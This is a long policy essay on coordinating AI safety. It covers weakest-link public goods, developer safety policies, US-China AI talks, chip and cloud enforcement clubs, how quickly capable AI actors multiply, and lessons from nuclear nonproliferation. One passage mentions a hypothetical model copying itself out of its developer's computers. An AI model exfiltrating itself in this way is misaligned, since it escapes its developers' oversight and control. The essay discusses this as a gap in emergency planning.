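The anonymous students in Van Huyck's experiment could not talk to one another. States can negotiate for years, inspect one another and move step by step, so they should do better. But states also face difficulties that the experiment removed, since every player wanted a high minimum, knew exactly how much effort cost and saw the lowest choice after each round.

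Uncertainty about other contributors' costs can by itself greatly reduce how much of a public good a group provides. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study weakest-link contributors who know only their own costs, such as two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy. In one of their examples, costs lie between 0 and 1, and a contributor with cost c ideally wants a level of 1 − c. If costs average about 0.09, the expected level in the best equilibrium is 0.82 with two contributors, 0.55 with five and 0.09 with ten. Each contributor holds back in case someone else has high costs, which gives the others a reason to hold back too.

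Barbieri and Malueg also describe a remedy that needs no punishment. All contributors report their costs, and everyone then provides the level preferred by the contributor with the highest cost. Nobody gains by lying, and with ten contributors the expected level rises from 0.09 to 0.5. A treaty that lets its most reluctant member set a common standard may therefore work better than one with no standard. The result assumes that members keep to the agreed level and that even the most reluctant one wants some of the good.

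### Agreements among AI developers

The companies that build frontier AI are few enough to form what Olson would call an intermediate group. Many have published safety policies that name warning signs and the safeguards each sign would trigger. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that these policies control decisions inside one company but do little to prepare several companies, cloud providers and governments to respond together. For example, no policy has a clear trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself. In such a crisis, the people in charge might be discussing their options together for the first time.

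Mengesha blames free riding, because a single company would have to pay for delaying a product or keeping emergency staff on standby. Companies also resist publishing exact triggers because vague ones leave them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, and in climate experiments that Mengesha cites, cooperation collapsed when players faced a catastrophic threshold but did not know where it was, even though they understood the stakes.

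Some company policies already depend on what rivals do. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is reasonable for one company under a weakest-link rule, since its extra care may be wasted if a rival is careless. But if every company did the same, the least careful one would set the standard for all, as in Van Huyck's experiment.

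Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would describe possible emergencies and each organisation would file a plan stating what it would do, when, and with what resources. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans in advance. Good plans might earn a company access to public computing, and a company that failed to act on its plan could forfeit a bond. Mengesha models the idea partly on the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report serious outbreaks within a fixed time. The registry could make companies' intentions clearer to one another, like the history that Weber showed to newcomers. A government would have to collect the bonds, so they would bind American developers more easily than Chinese ones unless both governments took part.

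### The United States and China in 2026

If two parties can sustain deeper agreements than many, the United States and China should be able to go further than the United Nations. Their record so far is modest. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive results. In November 2024 their presidents agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That short statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, partly because Russia had opposed similar language in other bodies and China did not want to be seen to differ from Russia.

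In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the U.S. version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

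In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. They agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the gap between the two leaders' public positions.

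Trump and Xi's most specific promise, as Bessent described it, was that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

These agreements are shallow in Barrett's sense, because neither government gives up much. An incident channel is also easy to maintain, since each side wants to use it as long as the other does. A promise about human involvement is harder to rely on, because a rival cannot see whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. Having only two parties makes reciprocity possible, but each must still be able to observe the other's actions.

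Domestic politics also limits the depth of an agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described officials discussing guardrails in September while Trump publicly rejected them.

### Can two governments stop misuse by others?

The United States and China might find it easier to agree on misuse by criminals and terrorists, because neither government wants its own hospitals attacked. In September, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. American and Chinese experts had already discussed the idea in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from the Brookings Institution's dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

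Kyle Chan argues that the two countries can do a lot because their companies make the vast majority of the best models. If only one country requires its models to refuse help with biological weapons, attackers will use the other country's models, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Common guidelines would close that gap. Chan also suggests sharing information about people who try to misuse models and using a hotline when an attacker disguises an attack on one country as the work of the other.

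Zheng Lefeng replies that cooperation between the two governments is necessary but "far from sufficient", because AI spreads faster and more widely than earlier strategic technologies and attackers will move to the least regulated system anywhere. Zheng wants them to agree on red lines and then take these to regional forums and the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon supports Chan's proposals but expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, because computers have no large, distinctive footprint for inspectors to find. O'Hanlon thinks such measures are likely to work only if the major powers cooperate instead of using advanced technologies against one another. Qi Haotian recommends starting with narrow projects, such as matching safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and building trust through repeated work.

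How much the two countries could achieve depends on which kind of model attackers use. With closed models, American and Chinese companies could apply the same safeguards and exchange the names of banned customers, and an attacker would have few good alternatives. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so common guidelines would have to cover the decision to publish them. The two countries' interests diverge on that decision. According to Roytburg, Beijing is using open-source AI to win over the rest of the world, while Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A joint limit on publication would also fail if a capable developer in a third country ignored it.

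### Clubs that bind outsiders

A small group of countries can sometimes impose its rules on others. Members of the Montreal Protocol threatened to ban trade with non-members in ozone-destroying chemicals and in products containing them. Barrett considers the threat credible because, without a ban, production would have moved to non-members and undone the members' efforts. When Russia warned that it would not meet its obligations, the members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and this worked. They never had to ban trade in products made with the chemicals.

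A club could enforce AI rules by controlling chips, cloud services or access to its markets. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. A few governments could therefore block supplies to anyone who refused inspections. Cloud companies could require customers to identify themselves before renting large amounts of computing power, and cut off those who broke the rules. The European Union relies on access to its market through its AI Act, which covers developers anywhere who offer general-purpose models in the EU and allows fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

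Whether the threat to cut off chips works depends on what each side would lose. Suppose a country's unsafe training run would do 15 units of harm to the club, and the club earns 10 units by selling that country chips. If cutting off the chips would prevent the run, the club gains by doing so. If the harm were only 5, the club would be tempted to keep selling. The country will accept the rules only if the chips are worth more to it than going ahead with the run without them, which depends on what it can buy or make elsewhere.

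Using the threat can also weaken it, because it gives outsiders a reason to make their own chips. In November 2026 Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that China was ordering few because it was developing its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. A club that controls chips can therefore influence who builds frontier systems, at least for some years. It has much less influence over someone who runs a published model on hardware they already own, because that person has no account for the club to close and may never sell in its markets.

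Outsiders object that clubs lack legitimacy because the members write rules for people who had no vote on them. The members may also use safety as an excuse to protect their own companies, since a chip ban helps the AI industry of the country that imposes it whether or not it makes anyone safer. Qi argues that broad restrictions could widen the technological gap between countries and make it harder for poorer ones to catch up. Qi wants the United States and China to help those countries build the capacity to manage AI risks instead.

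Barrett raised similar concerns about the Montreal Protocol. Its sanctions appeared to break the trade rule against discriminating between countries, although nobody had formally complained. He also thought it unfair to punish countries that had little interest in protecting the ozone layer. The members answered this partly by paying developing countries' compliance costs. An AI club could likewise offer safe access to advanced models and computing to any country that accepts its rules, and let those countries help write the rules.

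Supporters of clubs can reply that the people who would suffer from an AI disaster have no vote on a developer's decisions either, and that waiting for every country to agree could take longer than the danger allows. This argument is strongest where a club can act alone, as it can with advanced chips while nobody else makes comparable ones. It is weaker where the club needs help from outsiders, such as foreign police to arrest attackers or foreign laboratories to report a new pathogen. Governments that believe the rules are really meant to benefit someone else can refuse to help, or promise help and not provide it.

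## How fast does the number of capable AI actors grow?

Deterrence and agreements work better among a few capable actors than among many, so it matters how long the number stays small. A developer that wants to match a rival can wait for training to get cheaper, imitate the rival's model, steal its weights or hire its staff. People who only want to use a capability can wait until somebody publishes a model that has it.

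### Cheaper training

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as algorithms and chips improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects estimates of both trends. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 3.6-fold a year.

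Two real cases are close to that rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell about threefold a year.

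A follower can use published algorithms for free, but it needs skilled staff because large training runs are difficult engineering projects. Leading developers keep some of their best methods secret, which slows followers down.

Followers have to buy chips, which get cheaper slowly. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, hardware progress alone would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $18 million after five years. Export controls slow the spread of chips further, but some chips still get through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

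### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues model AI performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the dollars a developer invests, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into the model's performance, p. Both functions improve every year, so a given level of performance costs less and more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given investment also buys more performance, including for developers who were already ahead (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues took the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), by Tucker and colleagues, which described the same two effects for methods that need less training data.

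Suppose a large company spends $1 billion on a training run, a smaller one spends $100 million and a university laboratory spends $10 million, and that efficiency improves tenfold a year. After one year, the smaller company can afford a capability that takes a $1 billion run today, and after two years, so can the laboratory. By then, the large company's $1 billion buys what would have cost $100 billion at the start, so it is still the first to meet whatever new dangers come with better models.

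Narrow measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts the next word, improve smoothly as training budgets grow, but a practical ability such as writing working code may appear abruptly. Nobody can therefore use the smooth trend to predict whether a particular budget will be enough to build a model that can cause a particular harm.

The performance effect also fades where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains barely improve even the richest developer's results on that task. Attacks on badly defended hospitals may have a similar ceiling, in which case the access effect would matter more.

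### Copying a stronger model

A follower can also save money by learning from a model that someone else has trained. In distillation, the follower sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It pays for the answers and its own training run, but skips much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it published a version of a model from its rival Alibaba that it had trained further on the output of its own model, R1.

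Developers can slow distillation by closing suspicious accounts or hiding a model's reasoning. According to *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic sealed Claude's reasoning for this purpose in October 2026. A follower also cannot copy answers that the stronger model refuses to give.

That last limit may explain why, in the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did well on general tests but much worse at hacking. AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% on average, against 76% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

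The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links Kimi K3's weaker hacking results to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a copier would have collected few examples of that skill, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. This explanation is plausible but untested, and Moonshot may simply have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

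The weakness lasted only a few months, whether or not refusals caused it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks.

### Getting the weights themselves

Open-weight releases are the cheapest way for followers to get a capable model, because the developer has already paid for the training and followers pay only to run it. GLM-5.3's parameters take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each, roughly the combined memory of ten of the best gaming graphics cards. A server with eight data-centre processors can hold them and rents for tens of dollars an hour. Open-weight models often cost less to run than closed ones. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

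Only the developer or a government can hold up a release. After a release, hardware limits who can use the model, but not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

Someone who steals a model's weights pays for the break-in but not for the training. A file the size of GLM-5.3 would take about 43 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Limiting outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second would stretch this to nearly four days, which gives the developer's security staff a chance to notice. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. A state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so theft may add only one holder, while a public leak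 adds thousands.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of what works and which experiments failed. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral AI in April 2023 and published its first model that September. The new employer has to pay high salaries and still needs chips, so this route creates new AI developers only where there is a lot of money. Contracts and trade-secret law slow this movement of knowledge somewhat. California, home to several of the largest AI companies, refuses to enforce most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, but taking documents is a crime. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

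### A toy model of growth

How quickly falling costs add capable actors depends on how fast a capability gets cheaper and how many more actors can afford it at each lower price. Suppose, for illustration, that five actors can afford a capability now, that its cost falls tenfold a year, and that the number of actors with a budget of at least B is proportional to 1/B, so that for every actor able to spend $1 billion, ten can spend $100 million and a hundred can spend $10 million. The number of capable actors then grows from five to 50 after one year, 500 after two and 5,000 after three.

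In general, if the cost falls by a factor r each year and the number of actors with a budget of at least B is proportional to 1/B^α, the number of capable actors after t years is:

N(t) = N(0) × r^(αt)

A larger α means more small budgets for each large one. The sizes of American companies roughly follow α = 1, while large personal fortunes are closer to α = 1.5. Every row of the table starts with five actors.

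| Cost falls each year | α | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 4-fold | 1 | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| 4-fold | 1.5 | 40 | 320 | 2,560 |
| 10-fold | 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 158 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 10-fold | 1.5 | 158 | 5,000 | 158,000 |

Three years of diffusion could produce as few as 40 capable actors, which a government might still be able to monitor, or as many as 158,000, depending on two numbers that nobody knows well.

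The estimates that Pilz and colleagues collected suggest that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls about fourfold a year. But those estimates cover developers who train from scratch, and most predate large-scale distillation. A recent pair of models suggests a faster fall. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, an eleventh as many, and scored 148 on Epoch AI's combined index, against 150 for GPT-5. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and one pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

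The toy model counts everyone who could pay for training, including those who lack the skill or interest, and it leaves out the publication of weights. With a tenfold fall in cost and α = 1, about 16 actors could afford to train a model with the capability after six months. If one of them publishes its weights, anyone with a suitable server can use the capability the same day. For most misuse, how soon someone publishes therefore matters more than how fast training costs fall.

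### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure the lag by scoring open and closed models on the same tests and working out how long ago the best closed model first reached the level of the best open one. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). At times there was no lag. In the summer of 2024, for example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

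In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months so far that year. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the older closed model in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher raised the average lag to six months. The choice of rule makes more difference than the change from 2025 to 2026, which is well within the earlier estimate's margin of error.

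Hacking skill has spread somewhat more slowly than general ability. AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it tested on fewer networks than tasks. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

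Other measurements of hacking ability show a similar lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry found that GLM-5.3 was at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag was a little shorter for one important skill, building complete exploits autonomously. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 could do this five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to. In December, after testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held".

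Open models look further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret. An analysis of 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026 found a lag of about eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. For each benchmark, it took a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and timed how long after a closed model first reached each score an open model did. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason for the difference is that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public tests. The analysis also found that the lag had grown since January 2025, whereas AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk.

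The private-test figure could be too high, because testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty set-ups there can lower the scores. AISI also thinks its own tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Long-run comparisons are also difficult because every benchmark is the product of a particular era, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. A test that separated the models of 2023 may be too easy to separate those of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index designed to put old and new models on one scale. On this index, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

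Raschka's newest figures also show that the lag depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the closed model Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

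### Why the true lag is longer

All of these measurements count the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Its developer had the capability earlier, while testing the model, and some models never go on sale. Epoch AI points out that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If Anthropic had finished Claude Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been about four months behind at its release, instead of two.

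Counting unreleased models can only lengthen the lag, so each measured lag is a lower bound, except where testing errors make open models look worse than they are. The extra months before release help the developer and anyone it tells. A hospital with no special access learns about a new capability when the model is released, so the measured lag is closer to the warning time it gets.

The figures also describe gaps that open models have already closed. AISI cautioned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking skill that closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro have since repeated those jumps without an unusually long delay, but a future jump that depends on far more computing power could take longer to copy.

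### Who can build at the frontier in late 2026?

How fast the number grows depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be to count as capable. On Epoch AI's index in May 2026, models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta scored above 155. The best models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored between 149 and 152. By early December, according to Raschka, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on the index he used, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Amazon's Ergo 323.

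By a reasonable count, about five developers are at the front. They are those four and SpaceXAI, which Epoch AI lists among the five with the most computing power. Another five or so, including Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Amazon, are less than a year behind. All of them are American or Chinese companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Developers in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates have also trained models, but these have not been near the top.

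Computing power is a major reason the front group stays small. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the record for computing power at a single data centre had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a dollar buys only 1.4 times as much computing each year, the cost of a record data centre rises about 2.3-fold a year. In the toy model with α = 1 and fixed budgets, five actors able to pay for the record would shrink to two after one year and one after two. The actual number has not fallen this way because the leaders' budgets have grown enormously. Smuggling has not changed this much, since the $3 billion of chips that passed through Malaysia is worth less than a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

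Limited computing power is much less of a barrier to following a few months behind the leading developers than to overtaking them. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computing power, and on 1 December Amazon, which owns vast data centres, had a model within six months of the frontier. Following closely is easier than overtaking partly because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs.

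The number of holders grows much faster than the number of frontier builders, which may change by one or two in a year. Based on measured lags, a capability that starts with one or two developers becomes available to anyone who can rent a large server within roughly three to ten months. If the pattern Epoch AI found in 2025 still applies, it reaches owners of a good gaming computer within about a year.

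This growth in holders depends on a few companies' decisions. Most of the open-weight models close to the frontier come from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and now Amazon. If all five kept their next models closed, open-weight models would fall further behind the frontier until another developer caught up and released its weights.

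## Why did nuclear weapons spread to so few states?

A new AI capability can pass from one developer to anyone with a rented server in less than a year. More than eighty years after nuclear weapons were first built, nine states have them, far fewer than many people expected. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy (1963) said in *The President's News Conference* that "unless we are successful" in banning nuclear tests, there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might have to face as many as 25.

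About six states had nuclear weapons in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which had tested one device. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, so his figures described a world without one. The low number could mean that the treaties worked, or that the danger was never as great as he feared.

### Ten states and the controls they faced

Governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that states did not divert it to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections. In return, members get access to civilian technology,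 and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions.

| State | First test or finished weapon | International controls by then |
|---|---|---|
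| United States | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | None |
| Britain | 1952 | None |
| France | 1960 | IAEA |
| China | 1964 | IAEA |
| Israel | About 1967, no acknowledged test | IAEA |
| India | 1974 | IAEA, NPT |
| South Africa | About 1979 | IAEA, NPT, Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Pakistan | Late 1980s, tested in 1998 | IAEA, NPT, Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| North Korea | 2006 | The same, plus stronger inspections from 1997 |

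Five states got the bomb between 1945 and 1964, five more did by 2006, and none have in the twenty years since. South Africa built six bombs and had dismantled them by 1991, which leaves nine nuclear powers. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

### The difficulty of making the material

A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and the rest is chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate the two using a mass difference of about 1%. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a state then has to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

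The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. About 84% went to the two sites that made uranium and plutonium, and about 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. Spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a copy until 1949 because they first had to find uranium and build a reactor. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in under three years.

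*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that fissile material is also the best warning sign of a weapons program. A state can assemble a weapon unnoticed in a small laboratory, but making the material has usually required large plants or released traces that others can detect, so inspectors watch the material.

The difficulty of making nuclear weapons explains why poor states don't have them, but not why many rich states don't. Japan has over eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, and the IAEA assumes that eight kilograms are enough for one weapon. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium. In 2004, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, cited estimates that about 40 countries knew how to build nuclear weapons. By those estimates, roughly 30 capable states had chosen not to build them.

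### Alliances, superpowers and sanctions

Some of these states rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, which reduces their need for weapons of their own. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there. The United States then threatened to reconsider its whole relationship with South Korea, which in 1976 cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium.

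A security guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally does not always stop a state from building its own nuclear weapons. Britain and France both built bombs while they were American allies, and Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would risk New York to save Paris. A state may also decide against nuclear weapons without a guarantee, as Sweden did when it gave up an advanced weapons programme in the 1960s.

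*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, a 2015 article by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the nonproliferation regime began as a bargain between the two superpowers. Each new nuclear state, friendly or not, would reduce the power of both. But neither superpower wanted to hold back its allies while the other armed its own, so each needed the other to hold back its allies too.

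The history of the NPT fits this account. At the 1963 news conference, Kennedy also said he was hopeful about a plan for a joint nuclear force with European allies, which would have given West Germany a share of the control over nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union objected strongly, and the treaty talks made progress only after the United States gave up the plan. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Western governments pressured South Africa, and the test did not take place. South Africa built its bombs anyway, so superpower cooperation made the spread of nuclear weapons harder but did not always stop it.

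In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. In a RAND study, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to limit further spread. This account of their argument comes from *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

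In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that the threat of sanctions works mostly on states that never start building a bomb. In his view, sanctions have a misleadingly poor reputation because people judge them by states such as North Korea and Pakistan, which built bombs in spite of them. Suppose 20 states consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions discourages 15. The other five go ahead and suffer sanctions, and only one gives up. The imposed sanctions worked in one case out of five, but the policy as a whole stopped 16 states out of 20.

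In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws cutting off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or plutonium technology without proper safeguards. Miller found that most states that started weapons programmes after that had little American trade or aid to lose. But the threat has to be credible. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help there.

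### States that never wanted the bomb

Perhaps most governments never wanted a bomb, so outsiders did not need to restrain them. By most counts, only about thirty of the world's more than 190 states have ever seriously considered building one. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders want nuclear weapons, because the weapons are costly, provoke neighbours and have little practical use. He thought the exceptions were mostly leaders who feared a particular enemy and also had great national pride. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, opened their sites to each other's inspectors in the early 1990s, after civilian governments had replaced military ones.

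Lack of interest is hard to separate from the other explanations, since a government may lose interest because a bomb would be expensive, an ally protects it or it expects sanctions. Because interest depends on such circumstances, it can return when they change. In 2018 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible.

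Each explanation fits a different group of states. The difficulty of making fissile material is enough to explain why most poorer countries have no bomb. Alliances and the threat of losing them matter most for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. Domestic choices account better for Sweden, Argentina and Brazil. For hostile states with few ties to the United States, such as Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran, outsiders had to restrict supplies or use force.

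### How supply controls wore down

The wartime American plants that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers, were enormous. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb this way takes about 12 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at very high speed, need only about 250,000, roughly what two dozen American homes use in a year. A centrifuge plant can therefore fit inside a mountain, as Iran's plant at Fordow did, and gives off little heat.

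The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe worked on a simple centrifuge while a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release, he reproduced it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. The United States then persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to keep their centrifuge research secret, but other countries could develop their own. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp reviewed past programmes and found that small teams with modest equipment had often built working centrifuges without much foreign help. He concluded that supply controls could no longer be the main barrier, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

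Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a shorter route by bringing home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. He had worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch firm that supplied a European enrichment company. He helped build Pakistan's bomb, then sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network that included a factory in Malaysia, dealers in Dubai and engineers in several other countries. Export control was a weakest-link good here, because Khan could buy wherever officials were least careful.

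In October 2003 American and European officials stopped a German ship, the *BBC China*, that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later Libya agreed to give up its weapons programme. Inspectors found that many of its centrifuge parts were still in their boxes. Export controls had failed to stop Libya from buying the equipment, but a lack of engineers to run it held up the programme.

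Some states come close to a nuclear weapon without building one. Allison and Herzog take three strategies for pursuing a weapon from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A hedging state uses a civilian programme as cover to develop the ability to build a weapon, and puts off deciding whether to build it. A hiding state works in secret, and a sprinting state builds openly and as fast as it can.

Hedging is effective because the early steps of enrichment take the most work. Enriching uranium from 0.7% uranium-235 to the roughly 4.5% that power reactors use takes about two-thirds of the separation work needed for weapons-grade material. At 20%, about nine-tenths of the work is done, and at 60%, more than 97%. A state with a civilian enrichment plant can therefore legally do most of the enrichment work for a bomb.

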